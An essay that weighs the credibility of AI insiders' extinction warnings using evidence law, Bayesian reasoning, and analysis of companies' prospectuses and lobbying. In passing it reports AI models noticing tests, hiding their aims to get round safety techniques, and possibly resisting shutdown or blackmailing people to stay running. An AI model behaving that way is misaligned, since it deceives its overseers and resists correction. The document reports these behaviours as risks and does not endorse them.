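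Some of what AI insiders report is eyewitness testimony. Coxon is describing what he saw at work when he says that models notice tests, but he is making a forecast about a machine nobody has built when he says that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In an example from Goldman, a man sitting in a parked car with his eyes shut hears someone call out the make and colour of each passing car. He has some reason to believe the speaker until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. Insiders can plainly see the present systems they describe, but nobody can see superintelligence yet, and it is uncertain how much skill at building one system helps anyone foresee the next.

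I would not push this too far, and neither

 should a sceptic. Somebody who watches the traffic all day is probably a better guide to what may come round the corner than somebody who stays at home. If the methods for controlling today's models often fail, that is some evidence about the methods for controlling stronger ones.

Still, close contact with the evidence supports some warnings better than others. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its rivals but feared it would. David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and had probably read as much of its internal safety evidence as almost anyone. He resigned in October 2026 because he thought the companies were not nearly careful enough. But *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, who would have welcomed another warning about extinction, reports that Robinson is not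 that worried about it and that his concerns are more mundane.

Several prominent insiders, including Altman and Amodei, were afraid before they had seen anything like today's models, and Evan Hubinger worked at Yudkowsky's institute before he joined Anthropic. Their access cannot have caused that fear, though it could have eased it and evidently did not. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) reproduces a post in which Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". That may mean that seeing more makes people worry more, but it may also reflect the fact that worried people founded Anthropic and still run it.

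Geoffrey Hinton, who changed his mind in 2023, is a better example for the argument from knowledge. One of his reasons was that many copies of a digital model can pool what each learns, which brains cannot do. He had spent his career on the technology and had no earlier warnings to defend.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, employee-level access. This comes close to Goldman's check on the eyewitness, since people who don't work for the company can now see what its employees see. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, welcomed the step but thought that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab".

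### Why courts trust a damaging statement

A statement against interest is a claim that could harm the person making it. American courts normally exclude hearsay, which is roughly a statement made outside court that someone else repeats as proof, because the speaker might have lied, seen things wrongly or remembered them badly, and no lawyer can cross-examine him. Rule 804 of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* makes an exception for some statements against interest when the speaker is unavailable to testify. The statement must have been so contrary to his financial or property interests, or so likely to expose him to a lawsuit or prosecution, that a reasonable person would have made it only if he believed it. In some criminal cases the judge also needs corroborating circumstances. A New Jersey Courts committee explains the state's version by saying that people don't knowingly say things that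 harm them unless those things are true.

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Williamson v. United States* (1994) shows the limits of the idea. A deputy sheriff found 19 kilograms of cocaine in Reginald Harris's rented car, and Harris told a federal agent that he was carrying it for Fredel Williamson. Harris then refused to testify, the trial judge let the agent repeat what he had said, and Williamson was convicted. The Supreme Court sent the case back. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that "one of the most effective ways to lie is to mix falsehood with truth," and that only the remarks that incriminated Harris himself had earned extra trust. His admission that he knew about the cocaine counted, but his claim that it belonged to Williamson did not, because naming a bigger culprit might have shortened his own sentence.

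A listener can judge each claim in the AI warnings separately in the same way. Hubinger's remarks about extinction and about Anthropic's lack of a plan could embarrass his employer, which makes them more credible. They don't make his remark that Anthropic was trying its best more credible. When an executive says that his product might be catastrophic and that his company is the one to build it carefully, only the first claim is against his interest.

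Four justices would have gone further and excluded everything Harris said. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg pointed out that the police had caught him red-handed, so he could hardly deny his part, and confessing did him little further harm while it shifted the blame to somebody else. AI companies are in a somewhat similar position when they admit to danger after their models have broken into other firms' computers. The admission is weaker evidence than it would have been a year earlier, when they could still have denied the problem.

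The rule also guards only against lying. Someone who gives up a great deal to say something is unlikely to be lying, but people have made such sacrifices for mistaken beliefs, and Hinton's and Coxon's critics mostly don't accuse them of lying.

Researchers who dismiss the danger of AI also own shares, so the alarmed are not the only ones with interests. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero asks what a layperson should do when every expert may be biased, or when nobody can tell which ones are. Guerrero (2016), in *Living with Ignorance*, suspects that this is our usual situation, and it is certainly the situation with AI. It helps to ask of each statement whether the speaker had a financial interest in making it, and what they actually lost by doing so.

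### What the warners lost and what they gained

Hinton gave up his post at Google in 2023. He was 75 and wealthy, and might have retired soon anyway, so losing his salary can't have mattered much. The loss to his pride was greater. Landymore recalls in *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They’re Creating* that Hinton said he regretted his life's work.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked far more money. The company's exit papers asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused stood to lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused. That June, Kevin Roose reported in the *New York Times* that Kokotajlo's shares were worth about $1.7 million, the vast majority of what he owned. After Kelsey Piper of *Vox* exposed the arrangement, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's earned shares, so Kokotajlo probably kept his,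 but he could not have known that when he refused.

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, but staff there must stay for six before their shares become theirs to keep. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain "by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and had presumably collected their shares first. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* argues that each person who gives up real money to say he is frightened becomes harder to dismiss. However, Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, although he attacked that company as well. He also told interviewers that the money had barely entered into his decision, according to Free Press Journal. If so, the sacrifice is good evidence of how seriously he took the danger, though not of whether the danger is real.

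People who warn can gain things too:

- **Attention.** More than 115 million people or accounts had viewed Coxon's post within about a day, and he gave interviews to *Wired*, Axios and CBS News. *New York Magazine* put researchers who had quit on its cover.
- **Books.** Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, published a book of warnings, *The Coming Wave*, in 2023 while he was running another AI company.
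- **Jobs.** Kokotajlo now runs a non-profit that forecasts the future of AI. Jeffrey Ladish, a security engineer who left Anthropic in 2022, founded Palisade Research, which studies how AI might evade human control. He later decided that the field had plenty of research and needed people to explain it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes him gliding on stage on inline skates to join a panel on how to talk to ordinary people about AI catastrophe.

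Most of those who left are surely worse off financially, because a job at a charity usually pays much less than shares in a leading AI company. The effect on their status is harder to judge. Qureshi, writing up a podcast interview about Silicon Valley's culture, reports that "doomer" has become the lowest-status label there, though it hurts technical safety researchers less, partly because of pioneers such as Hinton. Someone who warns may lose the respect of investors but gain respect among friends who already agree.

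Speaking out has also become less risky. The current OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 right-to-warn letter did so anonymously, but by September 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs had signed the letter on pacing, most of them publicly. thezvi calls what followed Coxon's resignation a "preference cascade", in which people who had kept a view to themselves say it aloud once enough others have. Lower risk makes it easier to give a warning, whether or not it is true.

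### How much a warning should change a mind

Suppose, for illustration, that a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI poses a serious threat of catastrophe, and that an insider would warn with probability 0.6 if the threat is real and 0.2 if it is not. Out of 100 such cases, the threat is real in 10, and the insider warns in 6 of them. It is not real in the other 90, and the insider warns in 18 of those. The threat is therefore real in 6 of the 24 cases with a warning, so a warning raises the listener's estimate from 10% to 25%.

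The strength of a piece of evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. For the insider's warning, the ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.2, or 3. A professional campaigner might warn with probability 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.7 if it is not, because warning is their job. That ratio is only about 1.14, so the campaigner's warning barely changes the listener's estimate of the danger, even though the campaigner is more likely than the insider to speak up about a real one.

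| Who warns | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An insider | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 10% | 25% |
| A campaigner | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.14 | 10% | about 11% |
| An insider who gains from hype | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 10% | about 12% |
| A second insider, independent of the first | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 25% | 50% |
| A second insider, partly influenced by the first | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 | 25% | about 31% |
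| A second insider who would repeat the first regardless | 1 | 1 | 1 | 25% | 25% |

Sceptics care most about the row on hype. If insiders have something to gain from frightening people, for instance because their company is about to sell shares, they would warn more often when there is no danger. If the probability of such a false alarm rises from 0.2 to 0.5, a warning loses nearly all its value as evidence, even if insiders would still speak up about a real danger as often as before. A sceptic therefore only has to show that insiders would often give the warning even if there were no danger, not that a particular warning is false or insincere.

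Nobody has measured any of these probabilities, and the result also depends on the listener's starting point. Someone who began at 1% would end at about 3% after the same insider's warning. This partly explains why two reasonable people can hear Coxon and reach very different conclusions. The 25% in the example is the listener's confidence that there is a serious threat, not the chance of extinction. Someone could agree completely with Hubinger that the threat is serious, and he says only that the chance of extinction within a decade is greater than 10%.

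### Whether the witnesses are independent

The jump from 25% to 50% requires a second insider who reached the same view independently. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* gives a reason to doubt that insiders' views are independent, reporting that many of today's most prominent safety researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings, including his long Harry Potter fan fiction, as formative in their decision to join the field. If ten people became alarmed by reading the same author, their warnings are closer to one argument than to ten. Naomi Saphra, an AI researcher at Harvard, told the magazine that academics used to be wary of the field in the way people are suspicious of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

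Goldman had warned novices against simply "going by the numbers" when experts disagree, arguing that opinions that are not independent add nothing to each other. The philosopher David Coady agrees that counting heads is often a bad idea, but he argues in *When experts disagree* that opinions that are not independent can still add something. Unlike a follower who would repeat anything his teacher said, a colleague who repeats a claim only after comparing it with what she knows, and who would have objected if it were wrong, adds something even though she heard it from somebody else.

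When Joe Benton called his former colleague Coxon's account broadly accurate, he was confirming what people at Anthropic believe, which he could check. We can therefore be fairly sure that the fear inside the company is genuine. Benton's agreement is weaker evidence that the fear is justified, because the two men worked at the same company and probably knew the same arguments. Hinton and Bengio are more independent witnesses, since they came to the subject late and from university research. They aren't fully independent, though, because each knew what the other was saying.

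### Why somebody will always warn

Suppose ten insiders judge independently, with the same probabilities as before. If the danger is real, at least one of them will almost certainly warn. If it is not, the chance that at least one will warn is still 89%. Hearing that "an insider has warned" therefore raises the listener's belief in the danger only from 10% to about 11%. In a profession of many thousands, somebody will warn whether or not the danger is real, and the news will report that warning without mentioning the colleagues who gave none.

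The share who warn is much more informative. On these numbers, if three of the ten warn, belief should fall to about 2%, because seven people who might have spoken did not. It should be about 12% if four warn and about 84% if six do. The 84% is far too high in practice, because the ten would have talked to each other. The fall to 2% is also too steep, because people at AI companies may stay silent even when they are worried. Some have signed agreements that limit what they can say, as Kokotajlo was asked to, and others like their jobs or don't want to make their opinions public.

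The signatures on the July letter cannot show what share of researchers worry about extinction, because the signers chose to sign and the letter does not mention extinction. Only surveys that approach researchers whether or not they have something to say can come close to measuring that share.

In autumn 2026, Palisade Research published video interviews on a website called From Inside, in which twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic talk about superintelligence. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more, which he calls "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Kokotajlo says that a superintelligence would be about as powerful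 as a god and that probably nobody would control it.

According to SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admits on its site that it found interviewees through its own contacts, that people with something to say were more likely to agree, and that safety teams are over-represented. By the time of the report, it had recorded 22 interviews and released 12. Palisade Research's *About Palisade* also describes the organisation as a non-profit "aiming to slow potentially dangerous research". The only former Anthropic employee among the twelve is Ladish, who founded Palisade.

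None of this makes the speakers insincere. But an organisation with good contacts could have found twelve frightened insiders whether or not the danger is real, so their number is almost no evidence of danger. The interviews are worth watching for the reasons people give, which viewers can judge on their merits. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind gave a disarming answer to the suspicion that the warnings are all marketing when she told viewers that they should absolutely distrust what she says, because the lab pays her.

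### Why they keep building it

Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*, an Italian article about the interviews, compares them to a flight on which the captain announces that the chance of arriving is about one half, then starts the engines and stays in his seat. The most common objection to the insiders is that they would stop if they really believed what they say. This challenges the argument that their warnings are credible because they go against their own interests, since a person who warns but stays on keeps the salary and the shares, and so the warning costs them very little.

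Marks wrote that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, much as Coxon had said of Anthropic. Anthropic and OpenAI also hope that stronger models will work out how to make later models safe. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained this view in a September 2026 post, in which he also called a race towards self-improving AI risky and said he favoured binding rules to slow everyone down.

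Nanda gave a more personal answer in the Palisade interviews. He said he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk, and that the companies would keep building these systems without him. This position is consistent for someone in his job. He studies what goes on inside models, which might help make them safe, and if he resigned, Google would have the same models and one fewer safety researcher. The argument is weaker for someone who makes models more capable, as Coxon did for three years. Hinton used it too, with some irony, when he told the *New York Times* in 2023 that he consoled himself with the normal excuse: "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have."

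The reply is also very convenient for the person giving it. Saying "this could kill everyone" is against the interest of a well-paid AI researcher, but saying "it is safer if I am the one who builds it" is not, and O'Connor would have given the second statement no credit for accompanying the first. The second statement may still be true, but a listener has to judge it on its merits, like any other claim by someone with a stake in it.

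A builder who warns of disaster and stays in the job may still be sincere. People keep smoking after reading the warning on the packet, and keep working in industries they disapprove of. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of disaster also thinks there is a 90% chance of a different outcome, possibly a wonderful one, and may want to be there for it. Still, a warning from someone who stays is weaker evidence of conviction than a warning from someone who leaves, so Coxon, who left, is more persuasive than most of his colleagues.

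Some insiders reject the reply. Irving told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how far this is a coordination problem, and that they could stop on their own. Coxon asked lab researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway", or use the moment to call for different conditions. Nanda is surely right that Google would carry on without him. But Coxon was addressing all 1,300 people who signed the July letter, and it is much less clear that the companies could carry on without them.

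## The case that the warnings serve the companies

Many critics think the insiders' warnings are good for business, a charge with four versions that are often treated as one, although each needs its own evidence. Some critics say that talk of doom advertises the product's power, and others that it frightens governments into rules that keep competitors out. Groups that study the harm AI is already doing complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from it. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, add that the heads of AI companies now lead the panic over their product, whereas the makers of comics and games tried to calm the panics over theirs.

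A warning can serve a company and still be true, but it is weaker evidence if the company would have given it whether or not it was true.

### Doom as an advertisement

The historian Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay for criticism that accepts and spreads the exaggerated claims made for a technology. He applied it to academics, journalists and film-makers. Social media companies, for example, tell advertisers that they can steer people's behaviour, so a critic who warns that the platforms control our minds is repeating the companies' sales pitch.

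Vinsel didn't accuse the companies of writing the criticism themselves, so applying his idea to AI executives takes an extra step. The argument is that investors and customers can't easily judge how capable an AI system is, or how capable the next one will be. A maker who says its system might end civilisation therefore implies that it is enormously powerful. Reporters repeat the claim because it is frightening, which gives the company free publicity. Investors conclude that anything so powerful must be valuable, and governments decide they can't let a rival country have it first. Luccioni and LaCroix make this argument when they write that such a claim "implicitly certifies" the technology's power and market value.

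If warnings help companies raise money, executives should be gloomier when they are fundraising, and most of all in what they write for investors. The evidence on timing is mixed. Amodei published his call to slow down six weeks before Anthropic's share offering became public, which fits the theory. But he and Altman were quieter in late 2023 and 2024, when both were raising billions of dollars. Investors also don't seem to need the fear, since Nvidia had no trouble selling chips while Jensen Huang played down the danger.

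### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public, came out on 26 October 2026 and is probably the best place to check whether warnings of doom help sell shares. In it, the company wrote that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused it, turned it into a weapon or let it act with a high degree of autonomy. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, noted that Anthropic also acknowledged this concern "within our organization", which Evan Hubinger's post had already made public.

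Some less quoted passages are more informative. Anthropic wrote that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their aims, and that its ability to measure how well it has aligned them "may decline as a result". This supports what Coxon said about models noticing tests, and Anthropic could be sued if it misled investors. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic also warned that models might resist shutdown or blackmail people to stay switched on, and that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophe.

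Anthropic's risk section takes up 93 of the document's 335 pages, or about 28%. SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI company and listed its shares in June, used 38 of more than 250 pages, or at most 15%, according to KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026), an Associated Press report. Much of Anthropic's section, however, concerns ordinary business risks, such as losing key staff, running short of computing power, depending on a few large customers, and local opposition to data centres. Jay Ritter, a professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list a sprawling set of risks.

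Companies may also issue warnings for legal reasons, rather than out of hype or candour. American securities law obliges them to disclose the main risks to an investment, and Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* explains that doing so also shields them from later liability. Shareholders may sue a company for hiding a serious danger that later materialised, but nobody is likely to sue it for listing too many. Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market access* adds that a company does not necessarily expect the outcomes it lists.

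Anthropic's lawyers had very little choice about including an existential risk warning in its prospectus. The chief executive had given his odds of disaster in public, and a team leader had just publicly said that AI could kill everyone, so leaving the risk out would have been reckless. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had called the end of civilisation "a doozy of a risk factor" in September and tried drafting one. Jarvis (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*, treats the wording as a sign of what later AI listings will contain. If so, OpenAI's prospectus may include a similar warning, which would be no evidence of the company's motives.

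The tone of a warning in a filing is a better test than its presence, because companies have some legal freedom over tone. Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, called data centres in space "a no-brainer" in January, but by April the company was telling investors in its filing that they might never be commercially viable. Anthropic's filing was also calmer than its staff. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who publishes as thezvi, found in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the filing mentions extinction only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic plays down the danger "quite a lot" to sound like a normal company. If fear sold shares, Anthropic would have made its prospectus more alarming than Amodei's essays.

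A narrower version of the advertising claim holds up. KSAT describes the combination of enormous risk and enormous potential as Anthropic's main selling point, since the company courts business customers by stressing how careful it is. The founders told prospective shareholders that they had set up the company in large part to help the world get AI's benefits and "avoid its dangers". Anthropic has a reason to talk about danger because carefulness matters to customers only if there is something to be careful about. But a customer who buys the product for its safety will not want to hear that it is out of control.

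A company in this position also has trouble describing its plans without alarming people. Mowshowitz thinks the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", which means getting AI to build better AI, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it can't do this. Hubinger and Amodei fear this process most, so any honest account of it will sound like a threat to some readers and an opportunity to others. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

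### How investors reacted

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The company had sold 980 million of them at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it first proposed. They opened at $111.50, which valued the company at about $2 trillion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, compared with $75 billion for SpaceX, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

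*Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reported that the shares closed their first day just over $97, while American share indexes hit seven-month lows. Three trading days later they closed at $81.91, below the offer price. Analysts in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling* blamed doubts about spending on AI and the number of new shares on the market, not the risk of human extinction.

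So the warning neither scared buyers away nor, as far as anyone can tell, attracted them. An analyst quoted by The Korea Times thought some bought because they did not want to miss a rare chance to own part of a leading AI company.

Share prices are a poor measure of the risk that AI kills everyone, because an investor who sold in time would be no better off than one who held on. A rational buyer would therefore value the shares mainly by what they would be worth if people survive. Investors' calm does not show that the danger is small, and a rising price would not have shown that warnings of doom attract investors.

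The advertising claim best fits executives, especially founders. Amodei and his six co-founders own about a tenth of Anthropic, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price. The claim fits current employees who hold shares a little less well, since few customers have heard of them. It hardly fits a departed researcher like Coxon, who gave up his Anthropic shares. Outside theorists such as Yudkowsky have no AI product to sell, but they are closest to the people Vinsel had in mind, because their warnings may advertise other people's products.

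### Baptists and bootleggers

The economist Bruce Yandle published an article in 1983 about why some regulations last. His example was the laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays in parts of the United States. Baptists supported these laws because they thought drinking on the Lord's day was wrong, which gave politicians a moral argument they could repeat in public. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited because their legal competitors had to shut. This could happen even if the two groups never met and the Baptists were sincere.

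In June 2023 Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests heavily in AI start-ups, applied this idea to AI in an essay called "Why AI Will Save the World". His Baptists were the people who truly believe that AI might destroy humanity. His bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if the government licensed a few AI companies and kept out start-ups and open-source developers. He thought anyone paid a salary or grant to spread alarm was probably a bootlegger too. He expected the bootleggers to get what they wanted, as he thought they usually do, and the Baptists to wonder what had gone wrong.

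Others in the industry made the same accusation. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then at Meta, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying in an attempt at regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape the rules to serve themselves. Two years later David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The accusers had interests too. Andreessen's start-ups might have had to pay for the licences, and a licensing law could have stopped Meta from publishing models for anyone to download.

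According to this theory, the warnings help large companies by leading to rules that small competitors can't afford to follow. Suppose a safety law costs every AI developer $10 million a year. A company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million would spend all of it. The large company would then face less competition and could raise its prices. It might also help write the rules, since legislators need technical advice and the company employs the experts. If this theory is right, companies that warn of catastrophe will lobby for expensive rules that also apply to small competitors.

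In May 2023, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license the most capable models. He added that the rules should not burden smaller companies. Such a licence would still have protected the companies that already had these models from competitors trying to catch up.

### What the companies lobbied for

The lobbying has mostly been the opposite of what Andreessen predicted. In June 2023, while Altman was touring the world and calling for regulation, Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act. The company had argued in 2022 that officials should not treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves, a classification that would have brought strict duties.

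The pattern was similar in California. In 2024 the state legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to write safety plans and build in a way to shut models down, and would have made them liable for mass harm. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI opposed it, about fifteen months after Altman had signed the statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it.

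| Measure | What it would do | Who supported it | Who opposed it or wanted it softer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, adopted 2024 | Sets duties by level of risk, with separate ones for general-purpose models | AI Now and other civil society groups wanted general-purpose models covered | OpenAI, Google and Microsoft |
| California's SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | Safety plans, a means of shutdown and liability for mass harm | Musk, Hinton and Bengio; Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Meta, Google and Andreessen's firm |
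| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Anthropic | OpenAI wanted compliance with federal or European rules to count instead |
| Illinois's SB 3444, a bill of 2026 | Shields developers from liability for mass harm if they publish safety reports and did not cause it intentionally or recklessly | OpenAI | Anthropic |

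OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill is the hardest fact to reconcile with the public warnings. *Wired* reported in April 2026 that the company backed the bill, which offered protection from lawsuits over disasters such as the deaths of 100 or more people. A company that thinks such disasters are possible has an obvious reason to want that protection, though asking for it is unattractive. It would be a strange request from a company whose fear was only a sales pitch.

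The companies also finance opposing sides in elections. Leading the Future, a group of political action committees, which raise money to influence elections, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers include Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. It campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the state's law on frontier models. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more safeguards. If the warnings were a joint plan to capture the regulator, OpenAI and Anthropic, the two most alarmed companies, would probably back the same politicians.

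Anthropic is the better candidate for a bootlegger, because it did ask for laws. SB 53 mostly requires large developers to do things Anthropic was already doing, such as publishing a safety framework, so Anthropic gains a commercial advantage when its rivals have to do them too. But the main duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year, as Amodei pointed out in reply to Sacks, so those rivals are companies like Google and Meta. The start-ups Andreessen worried about are exempt.

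In September 2026, Amodei proposed that companies agree to limit the rate of progress, and this fits the capture claim better than anything before it. In most industries, an agreement among the leading firms to hold back their products would be called a cartel. The company in the lead when the limit took effect would also have a good chance of staying there. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will let in outside evaluators whether or not other companies do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

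The newsletter *Big Technology* objects that calls for a slowdown threaten the companies' revenue. Anthropic has promised to spend nearly $900 billion on computing power, according to The Korea Times, and it can pay for that only by growing very fast. Investors have come to expect such growth. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in three months over the summer, and that this was considered a disappointment. Anthropic therefore takes a risk when its chief executive argues for limits on the next generation of its product.

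A sceptic can answer that a company loses nothing by calling for a shared slowdown until other companies accept, and that the slowdown would save it money on the race as well as reduce its sales. Both points are fair. If Anthropic delayed a profitable model for months while its rivals carried on, that would be much better evidence against the capture claim than any essay. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the day of the listing Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" over training and releasing its systems, and "will not bend to either business or political pressure". This sounds firmer than the position Mowshowitz found in the prospectus three weeks earlier.

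Capture should also bring a company closer to the government, but Anthropic has had the reverse experience. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic has challenged the label in court, with mixed results, and warned investors that the dispute could drive customers away. The dispute was about weapons and surveillance, so it is not direct evidence about extinction warnings, but it suggests that Anthropic will sometimes accept losses for its stated principles.

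Of the four groups of speakers, only executives really fit the bootlegger's role, since they direct the lobbying. Many employees have asked for stricter rules than their employers wanted, and more than a hundred staff of the leading labs publicly supported SB 1047. The academics and outside theorists are Andreessen's Baptists, although Yudkowsky is an unlikely ally for a cartel, since the halt he proposes would put all its members out of business. Yandle's story also leaves open whether the Baptists are right, and alcohol does harm people regardless of who profits from Sunday closing laws.

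### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

The AI Now Institute in New York and AlgorithmWatch in Berlin, which both study the effects of automated systems on people, argue that warnings about extinction distract from present harms. Public attention and legislators' time are limited, and extinction gets the headlines because it is more dramatic than a biased hiring program. Officials then invite people who can talk about future machines, and they draft rules for machines that don't exist, while the companies face less pressure over the products they sell today. Luccioni and LaCroix add that this focus makes conflicts over land, energy, wages and data look like engineering problems that only the industry's own experts can solve.

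Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) turned this complaint into a formal argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* so that they could check each part. Its main premise is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives who want to regulate themselves dominate policy debates, leads companies to steer discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws for future AI. A further premise is that these effects distract people from present harms.

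They found little support for most of this case. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold, to $25.2 billion, between 2022 and 2023, but the simplest explanation is that people had just used ChatGPT. Executives are prominent in AI policy because they are rich and powerful, as they are in other industries, and tobacco and energy executives used their influence to play risks down. The claim that companies steer the discussion towards doom fits poorly with a complaint from OpenAI staff, who told the American securities regulator that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop them from reporting safety risks. Newsom also signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes in the same season that he vetoed SB 1047.

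The philosophers concede that some trade-offs are real. Removing bias from training data, for example, may do nothing to prevent extinction, and a regulator with a small budget would have to choose between the two goals. They also admit that the 2023 AI summit in Britain emphasised existential risk, although they think that is natural for an international meeting. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so this is not a neutral source. Their case also relies partly on a lack of evidence that the distraction happened, which is weaker than evidence that it did not.

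Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich looked for that evidence in "Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms", published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, and registered their plans in advance so that they could not adjust the hypotheses to suit the results. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. The researchers then asked participants how worried they were about various dangers.

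Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which bothered them much more than extinction throughout. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, in which each reader has a fixed amount of worry to divide among risks. It is weaker evidence about the effects of years of repeated coverage, and it doesn't directly show how a parliamentary committee divides its limited time.

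Later events also count against the stronger version, and some of the best evidence comes from Luccioni and LaCroix. They report that opposition to data centres became one of the most bipartisan issues in the American midterm elections of November 2026, and that San Francisco, the state of New York and Thailand had all temporarily halted construction. They cite a Colorado law on automated decisions, a British law against AI models that generate child abuse material, and a European rule, in force since August, that requires providers to mark AI-generated content. They also mention a growing number of lawsuits over deaths linked to ChatGPT. All this happened while warnings of extinction were louder than ever. Luccioni and LaCroix would answer that the laws are too few and that companies still escape responsibility for much of the damage, which may be true. But industries have often resisted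 regulation when nobody was warning of extinction, so the shortage of laws is weak evidence that the warnings are a distraction.

Anthropic's prospectus shows a milder form of the problem. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that it contains little about the risks to everyone else, and proposes a second prospectus for the public. Securities law requires companies to disclose what could hurt their shareholders, so Anthropic explained that a disaster could lead to regulation and damage its reputation. But the prospectus neglects the public's risk of extinction as well as present harms, so people who talk about extinction can hardly be to blame.

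The charge of distraction is about the effect of the warnings, so it could be right even if the people giving them are sincere. If it were right, it would apply to all four groups, including theorists with nothing to sell and researchers who resigned at their own expense. It would apply most to whoever gets the most coverage, which for most of the period was executives and a few famous scientists, and in September 2026 was Coxon.

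### Whether company chiefs lead the panic

Luccioni and LaCroix think the AI panic reverses Cohen's model of moral panic, because its main promoters are the chief executives, chief scientists and large investors of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The folk devil, which in Cohen's study was a group of young people at the seaside, is now an imaginary, almost all-powerful version of a commercial product. Meanwhile, the same executives ask for huge investments, subsidised energy and looser environmental rules to build the technology they warn about before China does.

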